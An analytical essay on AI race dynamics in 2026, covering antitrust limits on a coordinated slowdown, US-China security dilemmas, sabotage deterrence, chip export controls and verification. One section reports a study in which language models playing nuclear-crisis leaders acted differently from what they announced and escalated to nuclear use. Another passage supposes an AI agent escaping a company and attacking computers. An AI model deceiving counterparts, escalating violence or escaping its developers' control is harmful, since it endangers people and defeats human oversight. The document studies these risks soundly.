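Lawyers disagree about how a court would decide. According to Clubic, Bergmayer thinks the companies hurt their case by emphasising slower development, when they could have agreed on safety procedures and let delays follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition. Agreeing to be less careful also carries legal risk. Clubic cites the European Commission's fines of about $1 billion against carmakers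 that worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to make them cleaner than the law required.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Officials were sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson comparing an exemption combined with regulation to "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from new ones. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited companies to discuss specific concerns. A 2014 policy statement lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

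AI developers that slow down do risk being sued. Tom's Hardware reports that four subscribers to AI services have brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The lawsuit doesn't prove that there was such an agreement, and each of the pauses described here could have happened without one.

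Competition law therefore helps explain why developers matched each other's promises on evaluators but not on speed. The Sherman Act leaves each company free to slow down by itself, so the law doesn't explain why a company fails to do so. Altman also said that the companies don't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting to work on safety. A company that didn't want to slow down could use legal uncertainty as an excuse, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether its legal concern was real.

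### New models in October and November

Meta acted first, releasing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full in the week of 13 October. It claimed the models outperformed OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in areas including coding. Forlini reports that Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown, and that Meta planned to spend $145 billion on computing infrastructure and other capital in 2026, about twice its 2025 spending.

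The companies whose leaders had supported pacing followed with new models in November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Zvi, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon were also out by the day of Anthropic's share sale later that week. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI claimed to outscore Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

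A race model would predict this sequence. Meta, which had refused to slow down, released a strong model, and its competitors had all released new ones within about five weeks. But developers start work on their models months in advance, so most of these releases would probably have happened without Meta's release. OpenAI also had a cancelled model to replace. Amodei had never asked companies to stop releasing models, so a new Anthropic model doesn't show that he abandoned his proposal.

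Spending is similarly hard to interpret. Meta may be spending more because its rivals are, which would be an arms race in the strict sense, or because it expects customers to pay for its new assistant. Forlini describes a clearer case of one company reacting to another. After Meta's assistant reached the top of Apple's App Store in September, OpenAI announced a rival product called Dots.

The developers did not give up as much safety as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for a close race between hostile rivals. OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off its AI models' internet access. The company may have kept this precaution because doing so slows development less than Armstrong and colleagues assume, because another accident would harm the company too much, or because its staff wanted it. Any of these reasons would allow a company to stay fairly careful while racing.

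In his November essay, Amodei accepts much of the case for continuing to compete. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes that a leading company can persuade others to adopt better safety practices, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He now proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development. Legal limits would bind companies that refuse to slow down voluntarily, and the others wouldn't need an agreement among themselves that a court might strike down.

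## How states respond to each other's AI capability

The legislation Amodei proposes wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and no higher authority can make the American and Chinese governments keep an agreement. Each government has to guess what the other will do with better AI.

### The security dilemma

A state that arms only to protect itself can still frighten its neighbours, who can't be sure what the weapons are for. If the neighbours arm in reply, the first state ends up no safer. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A fortress, for example, causes little alarm because it is hard to storm and can't be used to invade anyone.

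| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States can't tell them apart** | Even peaceful states arm heavily and may strike first | States still alarm each other, but most can protect themselves |
| **States can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggressors remain dangerous | States have little to fear |

It is hard for states to tell whether a rival's AI model is meant for attack or defense. A model that finds security flaws in software can help its owner repair them or exploit them, and it runs on the same chips in the same building either way. The distinction is clearer for some military uses, such as a short-range interceptor drone, which can't bomb a distant city whatever model steers it.

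It is less clear whether AI favours attack or defence. Suppose that a power grid's software has 20 serious flaws. The defender has found and repaired each one with probability 0.9, and an attacker finds each with probability 0.5. The attacker then finds at least one open flaw with probability

$$1-(1-0.5\times0.1)^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

If better models raise the two probabilities to 0.99 and 0.9, the attacker succeeds only 17% of the time. But if the defender has repaired only 80% of the flaws, because installing updates takes months, the same attacker succeeds 98% of the time. The balance between attack and defense depends on how fast people repair their systems as well as on how good the models are.

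How states respond also depends on who gets the better model first. A state with a seven-month lead can use that time to repair its own systems, but its rival can't rule out that it is breaking into other people's systems instead.

### The case for racing

The White House argued in *Winning the Race*, its AI plan of July 2025, that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. It wanted fewer rules for developers, faster construction of data centres and power plants, exports of American AI to allies, and stricter enforcement of chip controls. This argument would apply to any important technology in which the largest supplier has an advantage, and it doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough.

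Some people argue that a lead in superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field, could give a state a decisive military advantage. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI companies expect superintelligence within three to five years if models keep improving with scale, though other researchers are more sceptical. If AI also speeds up its own development, those in front could pull further ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. Amodei warns that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

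*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) sets out Amodei's reasoning that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so a six-month pause would cut a seven-month lead to one month. In September 2026, Trump claimed a larger lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). By Amodei's reasoning, that would leave more room for caution, but Trump gave the lead as a reason not to put on the "brakes".

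The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May that the United States and China could discuss AI only because the United States was ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He may be right that a country that is behind has more reason to talk, but one that expects to stay ahead has less reason to accept limits.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks a step is missing from the argument that a better model leads to military dominance. A country could lead in difficult mathematics and trail in robotics. Drones also need minerals, factories, trained crews and supply lines, which a higher benchmark score doesn't provide. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, which need far less manufacturing, and weaker still if AI could quickly improve industry.

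He also points out that a large American lead could make China think it has little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the companies' work before the American advantage became permanent.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argues that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A rival might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if each side expects this, neither has much reason to try, so the threat of sabotage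 is stabilising. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already describes the great powers' position.

Suppose that a rival's dominance would cost a state 100. A strike has a 50% chance of stopping the rival's project and would cost 20 in retaliation. Let $p$ be the chance that the project, left alone, leads to dominance. Striking pays if

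$$0.5\times 100\,p>20,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>40\%.$$

If the rival buries its data centres so that a strike works only 25% of the time, the threshold rises to 80%. Protecting a data centre therefore weakens deterrence, even though it is a sensible precaution against thieves and terrorists. Missile defences can weaken nuclear deterrence in much the same way.

The main difficulty is that nobody can observe $p$, a criticism Jason Ross Arnold made in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state might miss a breakthrough that needed little computing power, or attack a project that posed no threat. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack everyone can see, but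 sabotage has to come before the harm, when the target can still claim to be doing ordinary research. Sabotage may also only delay a project, so a state might have to strike repeatedly, risking war each time.

These objections are serious, but they are stronger reasons not to rely on sabotage than to doubt that it will happen. A frightened state might attack a data centre even if the threat of attack had deterred no one.

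### Whether racing defeats its own aim

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this advantage would make a race to build it self-defeating. A rival that also believes in the advantage has a reason to attack before it loses the race. Developers in a hurry are more likely to lose control of what they build. If a government or company wins and keeps control, it may hold too much power for democracy to survive. These dangers grow as the usual argument for racing gets stronger.

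They also call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does but would rather race than be the only one holding back. The earlier example of a shared catastrophe can show the difference if a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 200 and a race also gives its winner a decisive advantage, which lowers the loser's payoff by 100. If both hold back, neither gets that advantage.

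| | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **State that holds back gets** | 50 | −120 |
| **State that races gets** | 40 | −80 |

If a catastrophe would be this harmful and neither state feared its rival gaining a decisive advantage, both would hold back whatever the other did. When they do have that fear, a state does better by holding back only if it is more than 80% sure the other will too. Two governments that both want restraint could therefore still race because they don't trust each other.

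Whether the real situation is a trust dilemma depends on what the governments believe. If one of them rates the harm from a catastrophe at 100 instead of 200, it does better by racing even when it is sure the other will hold back, so trust no longer helps. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in Shenzhen in November, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though he added that it needed watching. A leader with that view is unlikely to assign the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use.

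### Whether the race is partly a story

In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) think that "who is winning?" is the wrong question. They compared how the American government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 after its release in January 2025. The model was trained on reduced-performance Nvidia chips that American rules then allowed the company to sell to China.

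American officials took DeepSeek's success with these chips as a sign that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Xinhua's website presented it as proof that the controls had failed and that pressure only made Chinese firms more inventive. Users of Zhihu, a Chinese discussion site, noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. Reddit users focused more on Nvidia's share price.

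Liu and Widder describe a loop in which politicians use the idea of a race to justify spending and restrictions, and people then cite the resulting data centres and new institutions as proof of a race. The loop is plausible, but an arms race that starts and continues this way can still be real. In Richardson's equations, too, an arms race requires only that each side react to the other. Liu and Widder's evidence can show how people talked about one model, but not how much either government would have spent without the idea of a race.

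The United States and China may also be racing towards different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress because of constraints on their industry and Beijing's priorities. This fits Chan's testimony about efficient models and wide adoption. If China mainly wants AI in its factories, it isn't competing, for now, with any American effort to reach superintelligence first. But China could change its priorities after seeing how seriously the United States takes superintelligence.

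### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

According to the closing-window argument, a side facing certain defeat will gamble. Payne (2026) put language models in that position in *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

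Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that this was an accident. Twelve of the games had a deadline. The table shows how many games each model won against the other two.

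| | No deadline | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

Claude usually did what it announced while the stakes were low, but went further than it announced once the crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned to exploit this. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons every time, sometimes on the last turn, against opponents that had come to expect restraint.

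At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games, and 76% of games reached threats of an all-out nuclear strike. Full nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated an extreme choice by GPT-5.2. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

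The results don't show that the more capable model wins. Claude Sonnet 4, the oldest of the three models, won eight of its 12 games, but a model with even chances would do at least that well 19% of the time. Deadlines seem to have had a larger effect, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the two.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about states. Real leaders answer to voters, generals or a party, and they and their families could die in the war. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so models that use them in nearly every game are poor stand-ins for the people who have run real crises. An earlier study that Payne cites also found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated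 US-China crisis. One leader in the game was instructed to be risk-tolerant. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have made concessions look pointless.

The experiment is more informative about what could happen if officials relied on such models for advice. A model that seems cautious in tests without time pressure may give very different advice when time is short.

### Chip controls and China's response

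The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Nvidia's H200 is now the best chip China can buy with a licence. He added that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".

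Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that such rentals would supply about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026 and perhaps 31% a year later.

In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to close the remote-access gap in its chip export controls. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold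 at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company.

Losing 24% of its compute would set China back about 1.3 months, based on the Institute for Progress's earlier figures. The effect on the best Chinese models could be larger, because developers may rent abroad the chips they can't get at home.

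China immediately objected to the rule. Its foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

Unlike an ordinary arms build-up, US chip controls hold China back without raising American capability. They could ease the race by putting China too far behind to compete, or prolong it by giving China a grievance and a reason to develop its own chips. China's small orders for the H200 fit the second possibility, though they could also reflect the chip's price or the terms of the licences.

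The American government has asked much less of its own developers. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and China isn't a party to it.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

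Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the September meeting in Washington, they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

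Before Trump and Xi met in November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met for an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they were friendly but left the disputes over chips unresolved.

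After the talks, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That would go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the new commitment. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi makes a broader and vaguer call for AI to remain under human control.

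The United States and China disagree more openly about international rules. Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in 2025, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In Shenzhen, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports. Each position suits the country that holds it, because rules that share technology benefit a follower at the leader's expense.

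The United States and China have so far agreed on ways to avoid accidents and misunderstandings, but not on anything that would slow either country's AI development. A channel for reporting incidents could still be very important. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt warning might prevent China from treating it as an attack by the United States.

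### Which limits could be verified

In the trust dilemma, a state needed to be more than 80% sure of its rival's restraint. An inspection doesn't have to be perfect to provide that. Suppose that a state is 70% sure its rival is holding back, and that inspectors would catch a secret project 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the state can be

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.3\times0.4}\approx 85\%$$

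sure, which is enough. If they would catch a secret project only 30% of the time, it can be only 77% sure, and racing remains the better choice.

Limits on hardware are the easiest to check because inspectors can count chips, and large data centres use a great deal of power.

| Limit | What outsiders could check | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of advanced chips | Sales records, inspections, and signals from the chips that show where they are | Smuggling, or unreported production at home |
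| Computing power rented to foreigners | Customer records and ownership | Front companies |
| Size of training runs | Power use, and logs from the data centre | Disguising training as ordinary customer use, or finding methods that need fewer chips |
| Dangerous capabilities | Joint tests of a model | Submitting a weaker model, or adding the capability later |
| Human approval of military action | Written procedures and exercises | Changing the software, or approving whatever it recommends |

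The November chip rule relies on the customer records in the second row. Exporters must keep evidence of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't supply this information, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The threshold applies to linked data centres combined, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by splitting a training run among them. But it could perhaps rent 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites and use them for separate tasks, such as serving customers.

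Human control of weapons is much harder to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to define a major operation. Even a sincere promise could weaken under the pressure of war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders in that position could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. An inspector who saw an officer approve a strike would learn little about whether the officer or the AI had made the decision.

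The United States can enforce its chip rule without China's consent because the United States controls the chip supply. A limit on both countries' training runs would require each country to admit the other's inspectors, or neutral ones, to the data centres where it trains its best models. Trump said in September, when asked about working more closely with China on AI, "I'm not looking to open it up."
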